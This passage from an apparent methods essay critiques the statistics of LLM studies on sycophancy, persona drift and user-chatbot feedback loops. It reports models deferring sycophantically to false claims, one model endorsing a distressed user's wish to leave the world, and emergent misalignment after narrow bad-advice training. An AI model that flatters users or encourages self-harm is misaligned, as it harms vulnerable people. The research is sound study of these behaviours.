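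GEE does not require normally distributed intercepts, but it needs many clusters and gives no estimates for individual questions. The standard version also accounts for only one grouping, which is awkward when questions and models are crossed. An analyst who has already fitted a mixed-effects model can instead average its predicted probabilities over the distribution of questions.

Comparing the two kinds of effect can also reveal problems with the data. In the medical study's multi-turn trials, the odds ratio for physicians falls from 2.62 to 1.86 when calculated from the overall rates, while the ratio for trials without the verified answer falls much further, from 2.30 to 1.26. If averaging had shrunk both log odds ratios in the same proportion, the second ratio would have fallen only to about 1.7.

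The extra shrinkage probably comes from the dropped trials. Models gave a correct first answer 96.6% of the time with the verified answer in the prompt and 83.4% without it. The remaining trials without the verified answer therefore contain fewer hard questions, which makes the verified answer look less protective than it is. The question intercepts correct for some of this selection, but not for selection within a question.

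### Fixed or random questions, wordings and models

*Intuitive Logic Revisited* defines a factor as random when its levels are a sample from a larger population to which the researcher wants to generalise. Clark argued in 1973 that psychologists studying language often ignored this. They might compare reactions to 20 nouns and 20 verbs, then test only whether the result would hold for new participants. Such a test treats the 40 words as if they were the whole language. Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

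Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that tests that allowed for variation among only participants or only words could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, showed that the same problem affects experiments with sets of photographs or other stimuli. They addressed it with a mixed-effects model that has crossed random effects for participants and stimuli. Lin recommends the same structure for language models, with sessions in place of participants.

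Raaijmakers and colleagues objected that Clark's correction is often unnecessary. According to a seminar talk by Schuurman (2011), they argued that matching or counterbalancing the words across conditions removes much of the bias. The medical study does this for roles by pairing every question with every role. The objection doesn't apply to the study's finding about epidemiology questions, which comes from comparing 45 questions with 455 different ones.

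The study's wordings are harder to defend because each role has only one phrase, and the two phrases differ in certainty as well as expertise. The physician says "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that", and the layperson says "I read online that". Islam and colleagues tested how much wording matters by writing three paraphrases of each type of pressure. On the same items, with the same wrong answers, the bare statement "The answer is" produced a sycophancy rate of 62.5%, while "It's" produced 47.3%.

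On the log-odds scale, wordings of the same type of pressure had a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.94 between types. If the medical study's phrases varied as much as these wordings, the difference between two phrases would have a standard deviation of 0.45 × √2, or 0.64. The choice of phrases alone could then produce an odds ratio of up to about 3.5, which is larger than any of the study's role effects. Those effects are real for the phrases tested, but the study cannot show that the role caused them.

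*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that judging a prompt by a single generated answer is a form of the same fallacy. The ten repetitions in the medical study address this, but they are not a substitute for testing additional wordings of the prompt.

Ping and colleagues treated their five models as random effects, while Islam and colleagues treated theirs as fixed effects in their main analysis. Fixed effects suit claims about specific models, such as the finding that Grok 4.2 was much less sycophantic in multi-turn trials than in single-turn ones. Claims about models in general are better suited to random effects, but five models are very few for that purpose. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that most researchers would hesitate to compare two groups of five highly variable people, yet routinely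 use stimulus sets that small.

In the medical study's multi-turn trials, the estimated standard deviation between the five models is 1.72. If these were a random sample of models, the true value could be anywhere from about 1 to 5. Questions vary more than these five models do, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, but that may not hold for other models. The single-turn result is more secure because the gap there is much larger.

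A random intercept also doesn't make the other estimates apply to new models. The published 95% interval for the physician effect is narrow, from 2.53 to 2.73, but the odds ratios implied by each model's overall rates range from 1.2 for Mistral-Small-24B to 6.1 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Treating the five log odds ratios as five observations gives an average odds ratio of 2.1, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.7. Because this interval includes 1, five models are too few to rule out that claiming to be a physician makes no difference on average in models generally.

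The average effect across models can have the opposite sign to the effect in a particular model. An invented article reduced multi-turn sycophancy overall, but in Qwen2.5-72B it raised the rate from 7.9% to 12.6%. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), a study of moral judgements, presenting a story in Chinese made some models harsher and others more lenient, so the average effect was close to zero.

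*Too long; didn't solve* (2026) used random effects for five models to study whether longer prompts lead to more failures. The effect of length barely differed between models. Because there were only five, the paper sensibly treats that similarity as a description of those models and not as evidence about others.

### Real users as a further level

Both studies simulated users with phrases in a template. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied real users in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked US college students to use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. The 38 participants in the analysis sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything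 wrong.

Each model answered the dilemmas with no context, with a participant's chat history, with a short memory profile extracted from that history, or with unrelated synthetic conversations. For one model and one type of context, three replies to each of ten dilemmas for each of 38 participants make 1,140 replies. Participants and dilemmas are crossed, and the three replies are nested within each participant-dilemma pair.

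Jain and colleagues used linear regression with fixed effects for the dilemmas and clustered the standard errors by participant. This clustering is appropriate because all 30 replies for a participant share the same history or profile. The linear model also avoids the gap between conditional and population-average effects, since its coefficients are differences in percentage points. But because the dilemmas are fixed effects, the conclusions apply only to these ten dilemmas. Wolsiefer explains the same limit for psychological tests, where results generalise to new participants only if researchers reuse exactly the same stimuli.

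Memory profiles raised the rate of sycophancy by 45 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT-4.1 Mini. Full chat histories had smaller effects in these models, but raised the rate by 25 points in Llama 4 Scout. Neither significantly changed the rate in GPT-5.1. Synthetic conversations raised the rate by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the effect may come from having any long context. The team excluded 38% of the chat histories from the Llama results because they made the model produce gibberish, so those results cover fewer people.

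These figures may not be averages over all participants. The published equation lets the effect of context vary with the user's gender and politics and with how well the model understood the user. The reported coefficient is therefore the effect for someone who is neither a man nor liberal, and whom the model understood neither well nor badly. Only eight of the 38 participants were neither men nor liberal. The differences by gender, politics and understanding were not statistically significant, but 38 people are too few to show that they are negligible.

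Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, used invented users instead. They had GPT-4o write 500 short character sketches from randomly chosen traits, then attached one at random to each question. On dilemmas from the same forum, the sketches made nine models more emotionally validating but did not significantly change how they assigned blame. Random assignment avoids having many replies share a few users, but independently chosen traits do not produce a realistic population. A sketch also contains much less information than a profile of someone's actual conversations, and Jain and colleagues' prompt told the model to personalise its reply.

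In a second experiment by Jain and colleagues, participants rated on a four-point scale how closely political explanations from two models matched their own views. Chat history alone had no significant effect on these ratings. But explanations written with that history scored higher when the model had predicted the participant's politics more accurately. Each additional point of accuracy, on a five-point scale, was associated with a rating 0.20 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini.

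The participants supplied both sets of ratings, so a generous rater would tend to score the guess as accurate and the explanation as close to their views. The published equation includes the accuracy rating only for explanations written with chat history, so this generosity can look like an effect of understanding. An intercept for each participant would remove stable differences in generosity by comparing each person's own ratings of explanations written with and without their chat history.

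## A persona-drift experiment with repeated measurements

Persona drift occurs when a model moves away from its assigned or default character during a conversation, so researchers have to measure each conversation several times to study it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated measurements of language models that played a student with ADHD. Researchers use simulated students like this to test tutoring software, and the test is useless if the model stops behaving like a student partway through.

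The simulated student tells a friend, played by another language model, about the school day. Each conversation has 28 turns, half of them from the student. At a checkpoint after every four turns, four language models rate how strongly the student has just shown each of 18 ADHD symptoms, from 0 to 3. The team averages the four ratings for each symptom and adds up the averages to get a score from 0 to 54. A falling score means the model playing the student is slipping out of character.

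In the control condition, the conversation runs without interruption. In the other five, the student model sometimes receives an extra message just before its next reply. In four of these, the message either repeats the full persona description or gives a two-sentence reminder of it, and it arrives either on a fixed schedule (after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6) or adaptively, whenever the score has moved by about 4.3 points or more from its value at checkpoint 1. In the fifth, which is also adaptive, a separate model writes a specific instruction based on which symptoms have changed, for example to show more restlessness.

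### What each level replicates

The experiment has 25 repetitions of each combination of six conditions, four models and two personas, for a total of 1,200 conversations. The data have several levels below the conversation and a few above it.

| Level | Number | Claim for which it supplies the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom ratings | 604,800 | How ratings of different symptoms go together |
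| Questionnaires | 33,600 | How closely the four judges agree |
| Checkpoints | 8,400 | How the score moves within a conversation |
| Conversations | 1,200 | Whether an intervention slows drift in these models and personas |
| Models | 4 | Whether it slows drift in language models generally |
| Personas | 2 | Whether it works for other characters |
| Scenarios | 1 | Whether it works in other settings |

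The main claims are about interventions, and each intervention applies to a whole conversation. Each conversation is run separately and shares no text with the others, so every condition has 200 independent replicates for claims about these models and personas. Having four judges rate 18 symptoms makes each score more precise but does not add replicates.

The experiment has little variety at its upper levels. The two personas have the same description except for words such as "often" and "sometimes", so they are closer to two settings of one character than to two characters. A single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, played the friend in every conversation and wrote all the specific instructions. The reminder also has only one wording, which limits the conclusions just as the single phrase per role did in the medical sycophancy study.

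### The growth model

A mixed-effects model that describes change over time is often called a growth model. For conversation i in condition c, Leins and colleagues model the score at checkpoint j as

yᵢⱼ = α_c + β_c × preⱼ + γ_c × postⱼ + persona + model + aᵢ + bᵢ × j + eᵢⱼ.

preⱼ is 0 at checkpoint 1 and 1 from then on. postⱼ is 0 at checkpoints 1 and 2, then 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at the checkpoints that follow. Together they describe a line that can bend once, at checkpoint 2, which is called the knot. β_c is the change from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2, and γ_c is the change per checkpoint after that. Each condition has its own β_c and γ_c, which is called an interaction between time and condition.

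The knot is at checkpoint 2 because no intervention could affect a score before checkpoint 3. The bent line also fitted the control conversations much better than a straight one. A logarithmic curve, which falls quickly and then levels off gradually, fitted almost as well, so the knot is a convenient description and not evidence that something happens at turn 8.

The remaining terms account for the repeated measurements. The random intercept aᵢ now belongs to a conversation instead of a question, and the random slope bᵢ lets that conversation drift faster or slower than the average for its condition. The term eᵢⱼ is the noise at a single checkpoint.

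### Leaving out the random slope

The sycophancy models in the previous section had random intercepts only. For a question about rates of change, that is not enough. Suppose conversations' true slopes have variance τ₁² and the checkpoint noise has variance σ². The average slope over k conversations then has variance

(τ₁² + σ²/S)/k,

where S is the sum of the squared distances of the checkpoints from their mean (17.5 for checkpoints 2 to 7). This has the same form as the variance of an average over users, with S in place of the number of messages, so more checkpoints per conversation do not shrink τ₁². A model without random slopes assumes that τ₁² is zero, so it treats every extra checkpoint as new evidence about the average slope.

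We can use the published intervals to estimate how much leaving out the random slope would matter here. The standard error of each condition's later slope is about 0.094 points per checkpoint, and multiplying its square by 200 conversations gives 1.76 for the bracket in the formula. In the fixed-schedule conditions, changes between neighbouring checkpoints have a standard deviation of around 6 points. If the noise is independent from one checkpoint to the next, real differences between conversations account for roughly a third to a half of the 1.76. Leaving out the random slope would then make the standard errors 13% to 20% too small and raise a test's false-positive rate from the intended 5% to about 9% to 12%.

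The error can be far worse. In *Conclusions beyond support*, Schielzeth and Forstmeier (2008) simulated 30 animals in two treatment groups, each measured several times, with no true treatment effect. In one set of simulations, models with only random intercepts produced a false difference in slopes 23% of the time on average. They then took real measurements of zebra finch eggs, which get larger with laying order, and repeatedly assigned the birds at random to two imaginary treatments. Depending on the clutch, the intercept-only model produced a false treatment effect on the trend in egg size in 8.5% to 35% of runs. With random slopes, the rate was between 4.5% and 5.4%.

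The random slope also has to match the effect under test. *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* reports simulations of a three-way interaction with 16 repetitions per combination. A model that included other random slopes but not the critical one gave false positives 24% of the time, compared with 20% for a model with no random slopes. Including only the critical slope reduced the rate to about 6%.

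By this standard, the growth model of Leins and colleagues is slightly mismatched to their tests, which concern the slope after checkpoint 2, because bᵢ describes a single straight line over all seven checkpoints. If conversations differed only in their later slopes, the model would miss about a fifth of the variance in those slopes. With half of the 1.76 coming from real differences, the standard errors would be about 5% too small, which would not change any of the main results.

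In the simulations in *Accessible analysis of longitudinal data with linear mixed effects models*, leaving out random slopes severely inflated false positives when mice truly differed in their trends, but gave slightly more power when they did not. Conversations almost certainly drift at different speeds, so random slopes seem well worth the small loss of power in a drift study.

### The effect of specific instructions

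After checkpoint 2, the control conversations lost an average of 2.39 points per checkpoint.

| Condition | Later slope (points per checkpoint) | Difference from control (95% interval) | Reduction in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reminder | −1.86 | 0.53 (0.27 to 0.79) | 22% |
| Adaptive reminder | −1.74 | 0.65 (0.39 to 0.91) | 27% |
| Scheduled full description | −1.56 | 0.83 (0.57 to 1.09) | 35% |
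| Adaptive full description | −1.47 | 0.92 (0.66 to 1.18) | 38% |
| Adaptive specific instruction | −0.32 | 2.07 (1.81 to 2.33) | 87% |

The 87% is a ratio of two estimated slopes, and both are uncertain. Its 95% interval works out at about 79% to 94%.

The percentage covers only the later phase. In control conversations, the average fell from 27.5 at the first checkpoint to 7.6 at the last. Five steps of 2.39 account for about 12 of those roughly 20 points, so about 8 points were lost before any intervention could act. With specific instructions, the average fell from 26.6 to 18.9. The decline over the whole conversation was therefore about 61% smaller than in the control group, still a large effect.

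This effect would be hard to interpret even with better error bars. The model that wrote the instructions had seen the student's ratings on the same 18 symptoms that make up the outcome, so it could tailor the instructions to that measure. Each instruction was also visible to the student only while it wrote its next reply, which is one of the two replies covered by the next score. The flat slope may therefore reflect compliance with repeated, specific instructions more than a character that has become stable. Leins and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, and they call the comparison exploratory because no condition combined specific instructions with a fixed schedule.

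### The null result on timing

Adaptive timing did not produce significantly slower drift than the fixed schedule. The estimated difference was 0.11 points per checkpoint in favour of adaptive timing (95% interval −0.08 to 0.29). The upper end is about 12% of the control's rate of decline, so the experiment rules out a large average advantage but not a modest one.

A single slope also summarizes the fixed-schedule conversations poorly, because their scores zigzag. When the software repeated the full description between two checkpoints, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points. Over intervals without a message, including the steep first one, it fell by an average of 5.2. The messages came after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6, so they raised the scores at checkpoints 3, 5 and 7. A 3-point rise at those checkpoints would make the fitted slope 0.26 points less steep, simply because the last checkpoint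 is among them. That change is more than twice the estimated difference between the two kinds of timing.

When the team estimated each checkpoint separately, adaptive timing was ahead at checkpoints 4 and 6, the checkpoints that did not come right after a fixed-schedule message. This is weak evidence for adaptive timing because it also sent more messages, with a median of four or five per conversation for the reminder and the full description, compared with three on the fixed schedule. In additional runs with a fixed schedule of five messages, scores at checkpoint 6 were 3.4 points higher with the reminder and 4.6 points higher with the full description. An experiment would need to give both groups the same number of messages to isolate the effect of timing.

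### Singular fits

Some of the models produced singular-fit warnings. This happens when the random-effects estimates lie at the edge of what is possible, such as a variance of zero or a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 between intercepts and slopes. It usually means that the data contain too little information to estimate the full random-effects structure.

The model that compared the three adaptive conditions was singular, as were two of the models fitted only to the moderate persona. Removing the correlation between intercepts and slopes fixed the singularity in the three-condition model, so the correlation was probably the cause. The scale may have contributed. Scores cannot go below zero, so a conversation that starts at 35 can fall further than one that starts at 15, and high intercepts will tend to come with steep downward slopes.

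Leins and colleagues refitted singular models without the correlation and tried up to six optimizers, the algorithms that search for the best fit. The estimated slopes barely changed, which is reassuring about the computation but provides little evidence about the standard errors. Every conversation has all seven checkpoints, and with data this balanced, the average slopes are almost the same whatever the random effects look like. The random effects mainly determine the standard errors. The team acknowledges that the checks do not show that every variance estimate is adequate.

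A simpler check needs no estimate of the correlation. An analyst could fit an ordinary line through checkpoints 2 to 7 of each conversation, then use a t test to compare the 200 slopes in one condition with the 200 in another. Any differences between conversations automatically appear in the spread of the slopes.

The main result does not depend on such details. The standard error for specific instructions would have to be eight times as large before the interval included zero. But the advantage of the full description over the reminder (0.28 points per checkpoint, adjusted p = 0.008) would lose significance if the standard error were about 25% larger.

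Singular fits are more worrying when there are few clusters. *Fixed or random?* simulated ecological data from two to eight mountains and found that singular fits had too many false positives when there were few mountains. Leins and colleagues fit each statistical model to hundreds of conversations, but they would have had this problem if they had tried to estimate random effects for their four language models.

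### Four models or models in general

They treated the language models as fixed effects instead, because they had picked the four deliberately rather than sampling them from a wider population. The conclusions therefore apply to an average over GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B.

The published intervals for that average may even be slightly too wide. The equation gives each language model its own average level but not its own rate of drift. If Qwen drifts faster than Claude, the difference goes into the random slopes and counts as noise, even though every condition has the same number of conversations with each model. For the same reason, the main analysis cannot show whether specific instructions worked equally well in all four models. An average difference of 2.07 could come from four similar effects, or from large effects in three models and a failure in the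 fourth.

A claim about language models in general would require an analysis that lets the effect vary randomly by model, and many more models to estimate it. With only four, a rough approach is to calculate the effect in each model and treat the four effects as the observations. The 95% margin is then 1.6 times their standard deviation. The interval around 2.07 would exclude zero if the standard deviation was below 1.3, which seems plausible. For the advantage of the full description over the reminder, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.18 for the interval to exclude zero.

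Other studies suggest that models differ a lot. *ContextEcho* (2026) compared 23 models on a long coding session and found drift ranging from −0.15 to +0.83 points on a judge's scale, so at least one model did not drift by this measure. With a range this wide, the average of four models could depend heavily on which four were chosen. But this comparison has the opposite weakness to that of Leins and colleagues, with many models but only one session. A model that drifted little in this session might drift more in another, although the benchmark also includes a separate analysis of 57 sessions.

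In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns. They report that each model's debates ended in a separate region of a space that represents the meaning of text. As evidence, they take the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divide it by the first model's own spread, and find a ratio above one for every model. But this ratio is always above one. The average squared distance between two groups of points equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres, so two identical groups would score 2. A few debates that they repeated with different random seeds are better evidence, because these ended in similar places each time.

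The unit of analysis also affects the error bars when models talk to each other. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) resampled whole pairings of models instead of single conversations, which made the error bars in one analysis about 1.5 times as wide. That analysis had only five pairings, so even the wider error bars are probably too narrow.

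### Sudden breaks and smooth averages

A slope of −2.39 describes the average of the control conversations, but it need not describe any single one. Suppose the student in each of ten conversations scores 28 until the model abruptly drops the character, then 8 for the rest. If the first conversation breaks after turn 1, the second after turn 2, and so on, the average falls steadily even though each conversation's score drops only once.

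| Turn | Conversations still in character | Conversations out of character | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 24 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| 9 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 11 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The average falls by exactly 2 points per turn, but no individual conversation falls by 2 points in any single turn. A growth model would fit these averages perfectly.

Psychologists ran into this problem with learning curves. As *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts, Estes warned that an average curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. People who discover a rule suddenly, but at different times, produce a group average that rises gradually. *Slow or sudden* similarly argues that averaging helped create the impression that laboratory animals learn slowly, when many go from novice to expert quite quickly.

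The distinction changes what an 87% reduction means. If all conversations drift gradually, specific instructions slow the drift in each one. If conversations break suddenly, the instructions might prevent 87% of the breaks and have no effect on the rest. A developer would want to know which, because a tutor-training program can probably tolerate a student who is slightly less distracted than intended, but not one who abruptly turns into a helpful assistant.

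The spread of scores partway through would help to distinguish these patterns. At turn 6 in the example, half of the scores are 28 and half are 8, while gradual drift at a uniform speed would put them all at 18. Leins and colleagues tabulate standard deviations only for the first and last checkpoints, where the two patterns look the same. Neither pattern seems to explain all of their data. With the scheduled reminder, scores moved by an average of 5.3 points between neighbouring checkpoints, but the average net change was a fall of only 2.7. If scores only ever fell, whether suddenly or gradually, the two numbers would be equal. Some of the upward movement comes from the reminders.

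Researchers could also align conversations at their largest drop instead of by turn number. This makes sudden breaks easy to see, but it can make noise look like a break, because every noisy series has a largest drop. The result is meaningful only when compared with simulated conversations that drift gradually with the same amount of noise.

In conversations with a deployed assistant, drift can also come and go. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) labelled 455 of 4,338 assistant turns as drift. These turns formed 214 unbroken episodes, averaging about two turns each, in 160 of the 449 sessions. In sessions about physical wellness, the share of drifting turns rose from 3% at the start to 38% about two-thirds of the way through. The typical session had no drift, and those that did mostly had one or two short lapses, although the rising share could suggest that the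 assistant drifts steadily further within each session.

### Drift by topic on the Assistant Axis

Chatbots can also drift from their default character when no one has assigned them a persona. To measure this, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes and writes text. They averaged these while three open-weight models answered as themselves and while the models played up to 275 other roles, such as a ghost or a bard. The difference between the two averages is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its usual one.

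The team then had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation. The tested models stayed close to their usual position in coding and writing conversations, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three tested models, regardless of which of three language models played the user.

The published curves average over up to 100 conversations at each turn, and these conversations are nested within personas. For each kind of conversation, the researchers wrote five user personas, and a language model generated 20 topics for each persona. If the ICC between conversations with the same persona were 0.2, the 100 conversations would provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. Five invented people in distress are a small basis for a claim about therapy-like conversations in general, though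 the results are consistent across models and so are unlikely to be a fluke of text generation.

The curves also average different sets of conversations at different turns. Conversations lasted up to 15 turns, and the average at each turn includes only those that reached it. Suppose 50 conversations stay at a position of 10 and end after 8 turns, while another 50 stay at 4 and last for 15. The average would be 7 through turn 8 and 4 from turn 9 on, although no conversation's position changed. Short conversations probably don't explain the whole effect, but a second curve for only the conversations that reached turn 15 would show how much of the effect remains without the shorter ones.

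Like the ADHD scores, the averages could hide sudden changes. Lu and colleagues present several individual conversations. In one, Llama 3.3 70B moves slowly away from its usual position as a simulated user grows attached to it, and it eventually endorses the user's wish to leave the world behind. In another, Qwen 3 32B moves away as soon as the user tells it to play a criminal, then returns after a series of practical questions. Drift can therefore be gradual or abrupt, but the team chose these conversations as illustrations, so they don't show which is more common.

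Given the recovery, drift may be less cumulative than it appears from the curves. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the model's next reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on that message and not on where the model was before. If so, the average may fall because simulated users open up as the conversation goes on, and a model might respond in much the same way to an equally emotional first message.

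However, the analysis pools messages from all four kinds of conversation. Messages about code look different from messages about grief, and the average positions for the two also differ, so the content would predict the position even if nothing changed within a conversation. Subtracting each conversation's average from both the message data and the position data would show how much a particular message matters. Sending the same emotional message at turn 1 and at turn 15 would test this more directly.

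### Repeated answers to the same prompts

In another part of their study, Lu and colleagues asked 440 harmful questions after each of 2,750 opening exchanges, for a total of 1.21 million combinations. The opening exchanges used only 275 roles, which limits what researchers can conclude about drift and harmful answers. Experiments on model personas often have this structure because generating another answer takes much less work than writing another prompt.

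Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, handles nested data by setting the unit of analysis in advance. The study concerns models that become harmful on many topics after training on narrow bad advice, such as reckless financial tips. Nadaf found a small set of directions in a model's activations that relate to its persona. Blocking these directions during training reduced the rate of broadly harmful answers from 27.7% to zero.

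The unit of analysis is the prompt cluster, which is one question with its paraphrases and every answer to it. Nadaf averages within each cluster before comparing clusters, which makes the sample sizes much smaller.

| Data | Rows | Prompt clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the first-step experiment | 5,200 | 8 |
| Answers for each main intervention | 2,100 | 83 |
| Pairs of harmful and harmless answers | 195 | 75 |

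The 27.7% estimate has a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the 2,100 answers as independent would give an interval of ±1.8 points, less than a third as wide. The choice of unit also changes the estimate. Counting every answer equally gives 23.0% instead of 27.7%, because the model gave 50 answers to each of eight standard questions per training run but four to each of the others. A pooled rate differs from a per-user mean in the same way, with users in place of prompts.

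Nadaf reports that one test broke the study's own rule by using the 195 rows instead of the 75 clusters. The test examined whether a particular edit to the model's weights selectively affected harmful behaviour. The interval for the selective effect ran from −0.33 to 0.14 standard deviations, inside the band of ±0.4 that Nadaf had set in advance as too small to matter. If the rows in each cluster were near copies of one another, the interval would be about 1.6 times as wide and would extend outside the band, from −0.48 to 0.28. Nadaf therefore drops the claim that any selective effect must be small and keeps only the weaker conclusion that the test found none.

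Clustering by prompt does not account for variation between training runs. The main intervention used three runs of one 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf points out that resampling prompts shows how a result might change with other questions, but not how it might change if the model were trained again. For comparisons between separately trained models, Nadaf therefore adds an estimate of the variance between runs to the variance between prompts. Even so, all the results come from a single base model.

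## How users and chatbots influence each other over turns

Persona-drift experiments mostly measure the chatbot, while a script or another language model plays the user. Real users also react to what they read, so a warm reply may draw a warmer message, which may draw a still warmer reply. Researchers look for such loops with cross-lagged models, which are pairs of regressions that predict each party's next score from both parties' last scores.

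### Cross-lagged models in PRISM-X

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies for an earlier study. Each person had four sessions on different topics and talked to four models side by side in each session, which produced 8,473 conversations. Two of the models had been fine-tuned on people's ratings, one of them with a component personalised to each user. The team then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant.

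Another language model scored each message from 1 to 10 for sycophancy and for relationship-seeking, which means treating the other party as a social companion. The cross-lagged analysis covers only conversations with the two fine-tuned models in which the user sent at least three messages. It includes 486 participants and 6,784 rounds (a user's message followed by the model's reply) from real conversations, plus 6,767 simulated rounds.

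Write Uₜ for the user's score in round t and Mₜ for the model's. The two regressions are

Uₜ = β₀ + β₁Mₜ₋₁ + β₂Uₜ₋₁ + γP + a + e

Mₜ = β₀ + β₁Uₜ + β₂Mₜ₋₁ + γP + a + e.

P is 1 for the personalised model and 0 for the other, a is a random intercept for the participant, and e is the remaining noise. Each regression has its own coefficients. The second uses the user's score from the same round because the user writes first.

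| Trait and type of user | Model's last reply → user's message | User's last message → user's message | User's message → model's reply | Model's last reply → model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, real | 0.057 | 0.17 | 0.151 | 0.39 |
| Sycophancy, simulated | 0.057 | 0.27 | −0.084 | 0.25 |
| Relationship-seeking, real | 0.074 | 0.31 | 0.139 | 0.46 |
| Relationship-seeking, simulated | −0.016 | 0.58 | −0.084 | 0.64 |

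With real users, all four paths between user and model are positive and significant, so Kirk and colleagues describe sycophancy and relationship-seeking as mutually reinforcing. With simulated users, the model's reply was less sycophantic after a more sycophantic message, and the model's relationship-seeking had no significant effect on the user. The real and simulated results differ significantly on every path except the one from the model's sycophancy to the user's. GPT-4o wrote all the simulated messages, so the 486 twins cover many user profiles but only one simulator. Another model might simulate users more or less realistically.

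Taken at face value, the coefficients in the table imply that users and models can reinforce each other without escalation, because disturbances fade within a few rounds. If a model's sycophancy rises by one point in some round, the model's own persistence accounts for a rise of 0.39 points in the next round. The path through a real user adds 0.057 × 0.151, or about 0.009 points. After three rounds, about 0.06 of the original point remains. For relationship-seeking, the path through the user adds 0.010 to a persistence of 0.46. The coefficients provide little evidence about very sycophantic users, because 90% of the real conversations got the lowest possible score for the user's sycophancy.

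### Within-user and between-user effects

A coefficient such as 0.074 could be a within-user effect, which compares one person's messages after warmer and cooler replies, or a between-user effect, which compares people who generally get warm replies with people who generally get cool ones. The two effects can have opposite signs, as in this invented example with three rounds per user.

| User | Model's relationship-seeking | User's relationship-seeking in the next message |
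|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 |

For every user, a reply that is one point warmer is followed by a message that is one point warmer, so the within-user effect is +1. But the users' average warmth scores, with replies first and messages second, are (2, 6), (5, 4) and (8, 2), which gives a between-user effect of −0.67. This could happen if sociable people mostly chat about football, while reserved people bring personal problems that draw sympathetic replies. A regression that pools all nine rounds gives an effect of −0.5, which is wrong for all three users.

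A random intercept does not fix this. With m rounds per user, the model estimates a weighted average of the two effects,

β = (W × β_within + ψB × β_between)/(W + ψB), where ψ = (1 − ρ)/[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

W and B are the shares of the predictor's variation within and between users (10% and 90% in the example), and ρ is the intraclass correlation (ICC) of the regression's residuals. PRISM-X has about 14 rounds per participant, and the highest participant ICC in its regressions for real users is 0.12, which makes ψ about 0.34. A dataset with these values and the example's slopes would give an estimate of −0.26, which still has the wrong sign.

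Centring separates the effects. The analyst splits the predictor into each user's mean, x̄ᵢ, and the distance of each round from that mean:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β_within × (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ) + β_between × x̄ᵢ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

On the example data, this regression recovers +1 and −0.67. The published PRISM-X equations do not centre their predictors, so their coefficients may mix the two effects.

Topics can cause the same confusion within a single user. In PRISM-X, models scored highest on relationship-seeking in conversations about emotional wellbeing (3.78 on average) and lowest in those about controversial subjects (2.86). Users showed the reverse pattern, scoring about 1.2 points higher in the controversial conversations (averaged over real and simulated users), perhaps because asking for the model's opinion counts as relationship-seeking. Across these two topics, higher model scores therefore went with lower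 user scores, whereas the cross-lagged coefficient for real users is positive. Because every participant discussed every topic, centring on each participant's mean would not remove this difference between topics, but centring on each conversation's mean would.

### Lagged scores in short conversations

Centring creates a new problem when a predictor is the outcome's own previous value. Suppose every conversation has three rounds, half of the variance in scores lies between conversations, and a score in one round has no effect on the next, so the true lagged coefficient is zero. Only the last two rounds of each conversation can be used as outcomes, because the first has no previous score.

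If the analyst centres both variables on their conversation means, the estimate will be −0.5. The round 2 score is the outcome in the first pair and the predictor in the second. If it is high by chance, the first pair has a high outcome and the second has a high predictor, so within the conversation a high predictor goes with a low outcome. With T usable rounds and no true carry-over, the estimate is −1/T on average in a large sample. Longer conversations reduce this bias, to −0.05 with 20 usable rounds, but adding more conversations does not.

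Using a random intercept for each conversation produces an error in the opposite direction. The standard model assumes that the intercept is unrelated to the predictors, but the previous score depends on that same intercept. In the example, the resemblance between rounds is counted as carry-over, giving a lagged coefficient of +0.5. This leaves no variance for the intercept, so the estimated conversation-level ICC is zero, even though conversations account for half of the variance.

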